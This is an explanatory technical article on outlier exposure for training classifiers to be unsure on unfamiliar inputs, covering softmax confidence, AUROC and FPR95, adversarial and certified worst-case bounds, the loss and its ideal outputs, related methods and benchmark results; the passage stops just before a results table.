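# Outlier exposure: training classifiers to be unsure on unfamiliar inputs, and why it gives no guarantee

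## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is it measured?

Out-of-distribution detection means identifying inputs that are unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. It matters most for classifiers, which sort every input into one of a fixed list of classes. For example, someone might upload a selfie to a food classifier, or a self-driving car might meet an object that was not in its training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that the system should reject such inputs or hand control to a person.

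Outlier exposure is one way of training a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) named the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The classifier trains on its usual examples and on a large collection of inputs that belong to none of its classes. For these added inputs, an extra loss term rewards nearly equal class probabilities. The hope is that the classifier will then be unsure about every unfamiliar input, including kinds missing from the collection.

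### How a classifier arrives at a confidence

For each input, a classifier with K classes computes K numbers, the logits, one per class. A higher logit means stronger evidence for that class. The softmax function turns the logits z(1), …, z(K) into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a picture. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 67% for cat, 24% for dog and 9% for horse. The classifier's confidence is the largest probability, 67%. With K classes, the lowest confidence is 1/K, which occurs when all the logits are equal. This is 33% for three classes and 10% for ten.

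The probabilities always add up to one, with no share left for "none of these". They also depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each logit in the example makes the evidence for every class very weak (−8, −9 and −10), yet the softmax still gives 67% for cat. A classifier that produced those logits for a picture of an aeroplane would label it a cat, with the same confidence as for the first picture.

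Confidence doesn't have to be low on such a picture either. Raising the cat logit from 2 to 4 in the original example raises the probability of cat from 67% to 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many overconfident predictions to this fast growth of the exponential. When they fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%.

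That number is absurd as a probability of being right, but Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that confidence on real test digits tended to be higher still. A simple detector can therefore accept every input whose confidence reaches a chosen threshold and flag the rest as unfamiliar. This method, called "maximum softmax probability", needs no retraining and no examples of outliers. It became the baseline against which researchers compare new detectors, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) still describe it as highly competitive in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

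They also think softmax confidence measures the wrong thing. It reflects how clearly one label beats the others, whereas detection requires knowing whether the input belongs with the training data. If an aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, a cat–dog classifier will label it confidently. A blurred animal that could be either will get low confidence, even though it is the sort of input the classifier is for. The objection seems right in principle, but how much it matters in practice depends on which outliers the classifier encounters.

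### Which inputs count as outliers

The in-distribution is the distribution of inputs that the classifier was trained to classify. An outlier is an input that belongs to none of the classes or does not come from the in-distribution, and an out-distribution is any particular source of outliers. There are endlessly many out-distributions, and Hendrycks and colleagues realistically assume that nobody knows in advance which one a deployed classifier will encounter. Their experiments therefore use auxiliary outliers for training and separate test outliers, drawn from other datasets, only to measure detection.

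In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark suite, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) require that the auxiliary outliers used in training share no categories with the test outliers. They admit that the suite's first version broke this rule, which turned detection into ordinary classification of things the network had already seen. They also removed 1,203 pictures from one outlier dataset that showed objects the classifier was supposed to recognise.

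Some outliers are much harder to spot than others. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, the suite lists CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near outliers because their pictures also show particular objects, such as bottles and apples. Far outliers include handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. ImageNet is a much larger photograph collection with a thousand classes, so closeness in meaning is hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped its outlier datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, which makes near outliers for ImageNet hard to detect partly by definition. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the suite's grouping for both CIFAR and ImageNet.

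Inputs can also be unfamiliar without belonging to a new class. A change that introduces a new class is called semantic shift, and one that keeps the same classes but alters the style or conditions is called covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system that encounters a bicycle for the first time, which is a semantic shift, and one that moves from daylight to night-time, which is a covariate shift. A classifier should respond to the two differently. Zhang and colleagues point out that a blurry dog is still a dog, so the best answer is "dog". Most work on detection therefore aims at semantic shift, though Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious system might refuse any scan unlike those it trained on.

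Test datasets often mix new classes with changes in style. Pictures of house numbers, for example, differ from CIFAR-10 in both what they show and how they look, so you can't tell from a good score on them which difference the detector picked up. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) therefore introduced a dataset of new classes with minimal changes in style.

### Two numbers for a detector

Suppose a classifier has produced the following confidences on five in-distribution inputs and five outliers.

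| Inputs | Confidences |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 |
| Outliers | 0.92, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 |

No threshold separates the rows perfectly, because the outlier at 0.92 lies above three of the in-distribution inputs. The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots hits against false alarms as the threshold varies. This area is the probability that a random in-distribution input gets higher confidence than a random outlier. Here there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The outlier at 0.92 is below two in-distribution inputs, the one at 0.70 is below four, and each of the other three is below all five. That makes 2 + 4 + 15 = 21 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 84%.

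A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. The AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked, so it can be high even when the confidences are badly off. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% on the digit classifier that was 91% confident about noise. An AUROC far below 50% is a reason to suspect the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces an AUROC of 33% on a document benchmark to a supposed outlier class that was in the training data. When that class was left out of the training data, the AUROC rose to 91%.

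AUROC is the standard measure. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), for instance, mainly uses it to compare 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers. But because AUROC is an average over pairs, it can hide a bad failure. If the worst outlier's score in the table rose from 0.92 to 0.999, above that of every genuine input, the AUROC would fall only to 76%.

The other common measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which class is called positive. With five inputs of each kind, catching at least 95% means catching all five. If in-distribution inputs are positive, the threshold must accept every score down to 0.60, which also lets in two of the five outliers, at 0.92 and 0.70, so FPR95 is 40%. If outliers are positive, the threshold must flag every score up to 0.92, which also flags three of the five in-distribution inputs,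 at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, so FPR95 is 60%. The AUROC is 84% in both cases.

FPR95 values from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ on which class they treat as positive. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is a rate of false alarms on ordinary inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ordinary inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of outliers that go undetected. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) do not name the positive class in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, but their numbers fit the second convention. One of their house-number classifiers has a mean confidence of 0.946 on a set of manipulated noise images, with an FPR95 of 0.940. Those figures agree if 94% of the noise images go undetected with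 confidence near 1 and the other 6% have the minimum confidence of 0.1. If outliers had been the positive class, the FPR95 would have been close to 1.

The standard benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), originally counted in-distribution inputs as positive, but version 1.5 counts outliers as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers for citing one another while switching between the two conventions without saying so.

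Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that benchmarks often choose a separate threshold for each outlier dataset, whereas a deployed system has to use one threshold for all inputs. They took an existing detector for CIFAR-10 and set a single threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images. The detector missed 4% of the outliers from Tiny ImageNet and 51% of the house numbers, even though its AUROC on the house numbers was 90%.

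### An average, a search and a proof

All of these numbers are measured on unaltered outliers. A stricter test is to alter an outlier slightly to make the classifier confident. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate this with a photograph of a chimpanzee from CIFAR-100. They run several CIFAR-10 classifiers on it. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, none of them for apes, so the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

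A classifier trained with outlier exposure correctly gives the photograph low confidence. It also does well on CIFAR-100 as a whole, with an AUROC of 92.4%. This means that the CIFAR-10 image gets the higher confidence in 92.4% of pairs made up of one image from each test set. Because the AUROC is an average, it doesn't guarantee anything about a single image. What it can show about outliers that nobody sampled is a separate statistical question.

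The chimpanzee picture, like every CIFAR image, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. It is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers, which Bitterwolf and colleagues scale to lie between 0 and 1. The ball of radius 0.01 around the picture contains every valid image in which none of these numbers has changed by more than 0.01. Mathematicians call this set an l∞-ball, though it is shaped like a box. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, each value can move up or down by at most two whole steps, a change the eye can hardly see. Five choices for each of 3,072 values give up to 5^3072 images, a number with more than two thousand digits, so nobody can test them all.

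A program can search the ball for an image on which the classifier is overconfident. It works out which small changes to the colour values would raise the confidence, makes them, pulls the image back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran 500 such steps from each of several starting points and found such an image for the classifier with outlier exposure. One example is enough to show that this classifier's confidence does not stay low throughout the ball.

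A search that finds no high-confidence image proves much less. The highest confidence it finds is only a lower limit on the highest confidence in the ball, and Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) stress in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* that the search may have missed an image with higher confidence. In practice, a network's output can be completely flat around outliers, which leaves the search with no direction to follow. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that without a second kind of attack, some networks would have looked far more robust than they were.

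A certificate is a calculation on the network's weights that gives an upper bound on confidence for the entire ball. For a network that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained for this purpose, the bound around the chimpanzee is 22.7%. No image in the ball can exceed it, including images nobody has tested. The bound may be loose, so the true maximum could be well below 22.7%. It also covers only that one ball. The same chimpanzee moved one pixel to the left would normally lie outside, because many of its colour values would change by more than 0.01.

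For any one ball, the highest confidence that a search finds is at most the true maximum, which is at most the proved bound. The adversarial AUROC is the AUROC recomputed with each outlier's confidence replaced by the highest value found in its ball. The guaranteed AUROC uses the proved bounds instead. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the two, apart from sampling error when, as here, the search covers only part of the test set.

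On CIFAR-100, the network with the chimpanzee certificate has an ordinary AUROC of 85.6%, an adversarial AUROC of 48.2% and a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3%. The classifier with outlier exposure has 92.4%, 11.0% and 0%. Its guaranteed AUROC of 0% means only that no useful bound is available, while its adversarial AUROC of 11.0% is evidence that it fails under attack.

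## How does training on outliers teach a classifier to be unsure?

Outlier exposure leaves the design of the network alone and changes only the loss, the number that training tries to make small. An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples with the cross-entropy loss. For an input of class y this is −log p(y), which is zero when the classifier gives the right class a probability of 100% and grows as that probability falls. Hendrycks and colleagues add a term for the auxiliary outliers:

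loss = average over labelled inputs of −log p(y) + λ × average over auxiliary outliers of −[log p(1) + … + log p(K)]/K

The added term is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. For each outlier, this equals the ordinary loss averaged over all K possible labels. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, note that giving the outliers random labels would produce the same loss on average, but with more noise. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count.

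The loss term is older than the name "outlier exposure". Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, used it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from the cross-entropy only by the constant log K, so training is the same. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) also proposed it, as the "Entropic Open-Set loss", in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. Hendrycks and colleagues took the term from Lee's group and showed how much it improves with a large and varied collection of real outliers.

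### What one update does

Because log p(k) is the logit z(k) minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, the loss on a single outlier is

log[exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))] − [z(1) + … + z(K)]/K

Training needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each logit. The logarithm changes with z(k) at the rate p(k), and the average at the rate 1/K, so the gradient is simply

p(k) − 1/K

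On a labelled input, the gradient is p(k) − 1 for the correct class and p(k) for every other class, as *Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) derives. Averaging this gradient over all K possible labels gives the outlier formula again.

Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses produces the logits 4, 1 and 0 for a picture of a bicycle. The probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the outlier loss is 2.40. The lowest possible loss is log 3, or 1.10, which occurs when the three probabilities are equal. The gradient is 0.60 for the cat logit, −0.29 for dog and −0.32 for horse. Training moves against the gradient, so the cat logit falls and the other two rise. A step of size 1 would change the logits to 3.40, 1.29 and 0.32, lowering the confidence from 94% to 86% and the loss from 2.40 to 1.88.

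The loss has a large gradient even when the classifier is very confident about an outlier. With the logits 10, 0 and 0, the gradient for the top class is 0.67, close to its largest possible value. A loss that rewarded high entropy, another common measure of how spread out the probabilities are, would have a gradient of about 0.001 there, so training would barely change the classifier.

Equal logits minimise the loss whatever their common value, so logits of 5, 5 and 5 are as good as 0, 0 and 0. Dhamija and colleagues also wanted to control the size of the logits, so their "Objectosphere" loss acts on the features, the numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. It pushes the features of outliers towards zero and keeps those of ordinary inputs above a minimum magnitude. If the last layer adds no constants, zero features give equal logits.

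In practice, training changes the network's weights, which all inputs share, so it cannot set the logits for one input alone. An update on the bicycle also changes the output for a motorcycle, and perhaps for a horse. The method relies on this sharing because it can lower confidence on outliers that training never included. Sharing could also lower confidence on ordinary pictures, but the labelled half of the loss works against that.

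### The training recipe

Hendrycks and colleagues usually start from a trained classifier. For CIFAR-10, they train a Wide Residual Network, a standard image network, for 100 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the labelled data. They then fine-tune a copy with the outlier term for 10 more epochs, starting from a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1. For text, they train small recurrent networks for five epochs and fine-tune them for two. The outlier term's weight, λ, is 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

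They chose λ so that accuracy hardly changed, without looking at the test outliers. For images, they used stand-ins such as noise, pictures cut up and rearranged, and pictures with inverted colours.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, reuse this set-up with 128 labelled images and 256 outliers per training step. Ten epochs over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images therefore use about a million outliers. That is only around 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of web images that Hendrycks and colleagues drew on.

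Training with outliers from the start works better than fine-tuning with them later. On CIFAR-10, it gave a classification error of 4.3%, compared with 5.3% after fine-tuning, and it also improved detection. Hendrycks and colleagues still fine-tuned in their main experiments because training from scratch takes more time and sometimes more memory.

The recipe has changed little since. In *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues keep the ten epochs and the weight of 0.5. They replace 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew over offensive content, with a cleaned subset of 300,000 images. If there are fewer outliers than labelled images, the program can cycle through the outliers repeatedly, as in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases.

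The auxiliary set should not contain pictures of the classifier's own classes. *Taylor Outlier Exposure* (2024) examines what happens when it does. Given a clear picture of a cat, the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the logarithms of the other classes' probabilities are large negative numbers and the outlier loss is high. Cats mislabelled as outliers can therefore affect training more than true outliers do. The paper proposes replacing the logarithm with the first few terms of its Taylor series, a polynomial that cannot grow without limit.

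After training, the detector can threshold confidence as before. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the outlier loss works slightly better as a score, because it uses the probabilities of all classes, not only the largest one. The difference can be big when there are many classes. For a 200-class image classifier tested on Gaussian noise, using the loss instead of confidence raised the AUROC from 76.5% to 97.1%.

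### The ideal output at each input

The gradient gives the direction of one training step. To see where repeated steps lead, we can consider an idealized network that is trained on unlimited data and is flexible enough to fit its output at each input separately.

Take one input x. Let q(k) be the true probability that an in-distribution input looking exactly like x belongs to class k. Let d_in be the density of the in-distribution at x, which measures how common such inputs are, and let d_out be the density of the auxiliary outliers there. The contribution of x to the expected loss is

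−d_in × [q(1) log p(1) + … + q(K) log p(K)] − λ d_out × [log p(1) + … + log p(K)]/K

Collecting the terms for class k gives −a(k) log p(k), where

a(k) = d_in q(k) + λ d_out/K

The probabilities p(k) must add up to one, so raising one of them means lowering another. Moving a little probability to class k reduces the loss at the rate a(k)/p(k). At the minimum this rate must be the same for every class, because otherwise a further shift would pay off. The best probabilities are therefore proportional to the a(k), which add up to d_in + λ d_out. Dividing by that total gives the ideal output:

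p*(k) = w q(k) + (1 − w)/K, with w = d_in/(d_in + λ d_out)

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves that the ideal classifier mixes the true class probabilities with the uniform distribution, where w is the weight on the true class probabilities. If λ equals the ratio of outliers to ordinary inputs, w is also the probability that x is an ordinary input.

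Suppose there are ten classes and x clearly belongs to one of them, so q is 1 for that class. If d_in is nine times λ d_out, then w is 0.9 and the ideal confidence is 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91. If λ d_out is nine times d_in, then w is 0.1 and the ideal confidence is 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19. Where only outliers occur, w is 0 and the ideal confidence is 1/10 = 0.10.

As long as the weight λ is positive, its value affects the ideal confidence only where the two distributions overlap. At a point where they are equally dense, the ideal confidence is 0.55 for λ = 1 and 0.70 for λ = 0.5.

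As long as w is above zero, mixing in the uniform distribution also leaves the order of the classes unchanged. The most probable class stays the most probable, so in the ideal case the outlier term does not reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues had worried that it might, but they found no loss in their experiments and attributed this to the flexibility of deep networks.

### Where there is no training data

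The formula for w is undefined at any x where neither ordinary inputs nor auxiliary outliers occur, because both densities are zero and w is 0/0. Every a(k) is zero there too, so x contributes nothing to the loss, whether the classifier's confidence is 10%, 100% or anything in between.

In practice this gap is very large. Training uses a finite list of pictures, not the densities themselves, and the loss depends only on the network's outputs for those pictures. The network's output for any other input depends on how it interpolates and extrapolates, which in turn depends on its architecture, its starting weights and the optimiser that adjusts them.

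Lee and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which they trained small networks to separate two clusters of points in the plane, using 100 auxiliary outliers. When they drew the outliers from a square running from −50 to 50 in both directions, the network remained overconfident in areas close to the clusters. When they drew the same number from a square running from −20 to 20, the network was confident only at the clusters and unsure everywhere else, even in the outer region that contained no training outliers. They suspected that the effect of a well-placed boundary spreads outwards, as it did in this example, but the loss does not guarantee that it will.

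Choosing an out-distribution with a positive density at every possible image makes w defined everywhere, but this doesn't help in regions from which training draws no samples. Uniform noise, in which every colour value is random, is one such distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to tell CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. It did so perfectly, yet its AUROC averaged 46% on seven other outlier datasets, slightly worse than guessing. Noise could in principle produce a photograph of a bicycle, but the chance is so small that no training run will ever contain one.

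### Related methods

Several methods also train on outliers but change one part of the procedure, such as the source of the outliers. Hein and colleagues use noise images in their variants CEDA and ACET. Lee and colleagues generate outliers with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Normally the generator learns to imitate the training data. Lee and colleagues also reward it for making images on which the classifier is unsure, so it should end up making images at the edge of the training distribution. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and generator and training the classifier to be unsure about the new images.

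Hendrycks and colleagues got much better detection by training on real images than on generated ones. However, they used one network with default settings throughout, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned theirs separately for each kind of test outlier, so the comparison didn't quite test what Lee's group had intended.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that when some classes are much more common than others, the target probabilities for outliers could match the class frequencies instead of being equal. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object to a fixed target because a school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, and equal probabilities erase that information. Their target is a softened copy of the classifier's own output, made by dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 that is learned during training.

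In the bicycle example, a temperature of 2 would give the target 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, and the gradient on the cat logit would be 0.20 instead of 0.60. Wan and colleagues support the change with a theorem, but it only limits how far apart the average scores of ordinary inputs and outliers can be, and doesn't prove that uniform targets do worse. Their experiments are better evidence, because their FPR95 was 0.6 to 9.1 points lower than that of outlier exposure.

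Tamang and colleagues keep the uniform target and add a penalty when the classifier's confidence on ordinary images does not exceed its confidence on outliers by a chosen margin. The same idea works for models without classes. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a network that estimates how probable an image is, with a loss that penalizes it unless it rates outliers as less probable than ordinary images by a margin.

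Another approach is to give the classifier an extra output for "none of these", known as a reject class or background class. The outliers then become ordinary training examples with that label. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) recommends this partly because it is simple, requiring only plain cross-entropy and no new loss weight to tune. Dhamija and colleagues think a single reject class is unsuitable because it forces all unknown inputs into one region of the network's feature space, however different they are. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) addresses this by using many reject classes, one for each rare skin condition in the training outliers.

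The extra output can also be separate from the classes. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network with an added branch that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how much to trust the classification. They trained this branch to output low values on auxiliary outliers and left the loss on the class probabilities unchanged.

Liu and colleagues work with the overall level of the logits, which the softmax throws away. They define the energy of an input as

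E = −log[exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

The logits 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.41. Subtracting 10 from each logit raises the energy to 7.59, reflecting the drop in evidence. In one published example, a standard CIFAR-10 classifier was 99% confident about a picture of a house number and almost 100% confident about a CIFAR-10 picture. The two energies, −7.11 and −11.19, were easier to tell apart.

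Liu and colleagues' training loss widens the energy gap between ordinary inputs and outliers. It penalizes an ordinary input whose energy is above a margin m_in, and an outlier whose energy is below a margin m_out, by the square of the difference. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, the loss would still penalize both pictures in the example, so training would raise the house number's energy and lower the genuine picture's. Liu and colleagues print their candidate values for the two margins the other way round, apparently by mistake, since the loss makes sense only if m_in is lower. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes a version that feeds the energy into a yes-or-no classifier and generates artificial outliers in the network's feature space.

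### Different losses, the same two quantities

Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that many of these methods, though they look quite different, estimate combinations of the same two quantities. One is w, the probability that the input comes from the in-distribution and not from the auxiliary outliers. The other is q_max, the true probability of the most likely class. They worked out the ideal output for each loss, as above for outlier exposure, and then the score a detector would compute from it.

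| Training method | Score used for detection | Ideal value of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no output for "in-distribution" | Its probability | w |
| Reject class | One minus the reject probability | w |
| Energy margin | Negative energy | Rises steadily with w |
| Reject class | Largest probability among the real classes | w × q_max |
| Outlier exposure | Confidence | w × (q_max − 1/K) + 1/K |

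The ideal energy is w × m_in + (1 − w) × m_out, a weighted average of the margins, so an ideal energy detector ranks inputs exactly as a simple yes-or-no classifier would.

The scores can rank two inputs differently by familiarity. Suppose there are ten classes. One picture has a clear class but only a 60% chance of being in-distribution (w = 0.6, q_max = 1). Another is certainly in-distribution but ambiguous (w = 1, q_max = 0.62). The ambiguous picture scores higher on w (1 to 0.6) and slightly higher on the product of w and q_max (0.62 to 0.60), but lower under outlier exposure (0.62 to 0.64).

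Bitterwolf and colleagues give an extreme case. One-euro coins have a common side, which is the same in every country, and a national side. A classifier that has to name the country can do no better than equal probabilities when it sees the common side. If the auxiliary outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the classifier to give equal probabilities for them too. The detector then can't separate the common side from the chips, even though they look nothing alike and it has seen both in training, while a classifier with a reject class can separate them easily.

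If the outliers met in use came from the same distribution as the auxiliary ones, w alone would be the best possible score. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) includes q_max because the system should also refuse ordinary inputs that are too hard to classify. The optimal rule then combines the largest class probability with the ratio of the two densities. q_max also helps when the outliers met in use are unlike the auxiliary ones, because it doesn't depend on the auxiliary outliers.

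Bitterwolf and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training most of the methods with the same network, schedule and outliers. They measured FPR95, here the share of outliers missed. On average across five combinations of datasets, a plain classifier missed 61%. Outlier exposure missed 19.5%, a reject class missed between 19.3% and 19.6% depending on the score, and a classifier combined with a yes-or-no output missed 18.4%. No method was best in all five settings.

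The averages hide a trade-off. On CIFAR-10, a network with a reject class missed 2% of house numbers and 72% of CIFAR-100 images when the score was w. When the score was the product, it missed 8% and 55%, close to outlier exposure's 10% and 54%. Class information thus seems to improve detection of near outliers but slightly worsen detection of some far ones.

That may explain why two groups disagree about the energy method. Liu and colleagues found it better than outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, with 3.3% of outliers missed against 8.5%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found it worse, with 18.6% against 15.2%. The groups used different auxiliary outliers, and Bitterwolf's group fine-tuned the energy model but trained the others from scratch. Bitterwolf's group also tested on CIFAR-100, where energy did badly, while Liu's tests had no such near outliers.

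The formulas describe ideal outputs, which real training may approach very slowly or never. They also leave out the effect of shared layers. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier and a yes-or-no output on top of shared layers, the classifier's own confidence became a much better detector, missing 29% of outliers instead of 53%. The classifier's part of the loss used only labelled images, so the improvement must have come through the shared layers. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the same arrangement made almost no difference, and the classifier's confidence missed 67% of outliers instead of 68%.

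## How well does outlier exposure do on benchmarks?

Outlier exposure improved average detection on every classifier in its first published tests. In 2018 Hendrycks and colleagues compared their briefly fine-tuned classifiers with the originals on test outliers not used in training or tuning. They used confidence as the score for both. Each figure below is averaged over ten runs and over eight or nine sources of test outliers, such as noise, textures and scenery. FPR95 here is the rate of false alarms on ordinary images.

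| Classifier | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The method also worked on text, with Wikipedia sentences as the auxiliary outliers. It raised the AUROC from 82.7% to 97.7% for a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts by topic (the 20 Newsgroups dataset), and from 61.6% to 89.3% for one that labels film reviews as positive or negative.

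Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a version of outlier exposure on small recurrent language models. The added loss trained the models to assign equal probability to every possible next word or character in Wikipedia passages. The detector flagged text to which the model assigned low probability. The AUROC for separating newspaper text from emails, blogs and other web writing rose from 81.2% to 99.2% for models that predict words, and from 77.5% to 86.3% for models that predict characters.

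The image averages are somewhat inflated because three of the eight test sources for the CIFAR classifiers are artificial (two kinds of random noise and a set of computer-drawn blobs). Without them, the average AUROC after outlier exposure drops from 97.8% to 96.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 87.9% to 83.5% for CIFAR-100.

Hendrycks and colleagues also measured calibration, which AUROC doesn't measure. A calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. They tested on equal numbers of ordinary images and outliers, and counted every answer on an outlier as wrong. For CIFAR-10, outlier exposure reduced the typical (root-mean-square) gap between confidence and accuracy from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points. They had already applied a standard correction to the confidences of both classifiers, with and without outlier exposure.

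On CIFAR-10, training with Lee and colleagues' generated outliers raised the AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same network on real outlier images then raised it to 97.2%. Most of the gain came with the real images, though the 97.2% reflects both kinds of training.

### Smaller gains on near outliers

A year later, Meinke and Hein compared ten methods on 28 pairings of a classifier with a source of test outliers. Methods that needed outliers for training or tuning mostly used the same web images, and Meinke and Hein did not tune any method to a particular test set. Outlier exposure did best overall, together with their own method, a modified network that comes with a proof.

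The gain depended heavily on the test outliers. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 78.8% to 93.5% on house numbers and from 81.0% to 95.4% on pictures of classrooms. The AUROC rose by only three points on CIFAR-10 images, which are near outliers (78.6% to 81.6%), and on ImageNet photographs of objects outside the CIFAR classes (80.8% to 83.8%).

The original experiments contain even weaker results of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier improved from 75.4% to 75.7% on CIFAR-10. Their scene classifier improved from 61.5% to 63.1% on 69 kinds of scene that it hadn't learned, and its FPR95 stayed at about 87%. Both classifiers had large average gains, so the averages don't show how little the method helped on these tests.

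Outlier exposure can still help with near outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, Meinke and Hein measured a rise from 87.3% to 95.3%. This test may favour the method, though, because both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which also supplied the auxiliary outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the training outliers, but other pictures of the same kinds of object could remain.

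### Against detectors that need no retraining

Many detectors, known as "post-hoc" methods, leave the classifier unchanged and compute a better score from its logits or features. They are the most practical alternatives to outlier exposure because they need neither retraining nor a collection of outliers.

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested 20 post-hoc detectors and outlier exposure under the same conditions, with three training runs for each classifier. The auxiliary outliers for the two CIFAR classifiers came from 597 ImageNet categories that don't appear in the test outliers. For ImageNet-200, which uses 200 of ImageNet's classes, they came from the other 800. The table gives the AUROC on near outliers, then on far outliers. Each number in the third column is the best result from any of the 20 detectors, and no single detector achieves all of them.

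| In-distribution | Plain confidence | Best post-hoc detector | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% / 90.7% | 90.6% / 93.5% | 94.8% / 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% / 77.8% | 81.1% / 82.9% | 88.3% / 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% / 90.1% | 83.7% / 93.9% | 84.8% / 89.0% |

Outlier exposure wins on near outliers in all three rows, though by only one point on ImageNet-200. On far outliers it wins only on CIFAR-10, where LogitNorm, a training method that uses no outliers, does slightly better at 96.7%. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure does worse on far outliers than plain confidence from an ordinary classifier.

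The older experiments showed the opposite, with large gains on far outliers and small ones on near outliers. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that auxiliary outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. For CIFAR-100, their auxiliary images resemble those in Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-outlier test sets. So a high near-outlier score does not necessarily mean the classifier has learned to recognise all near outliers.

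### ImageNet and the newest variants

Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure on the full ImageNet task. They found it hard to collect auxiliary images that didn't overlap with the test outliers, and no method of this type had yet succeeded at that scale.

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet task. Its FPR95 is the share of outliers missed, so it isn't comparable with the 2018 figures. Each cell gives the AUROC first and the FPR95 second.

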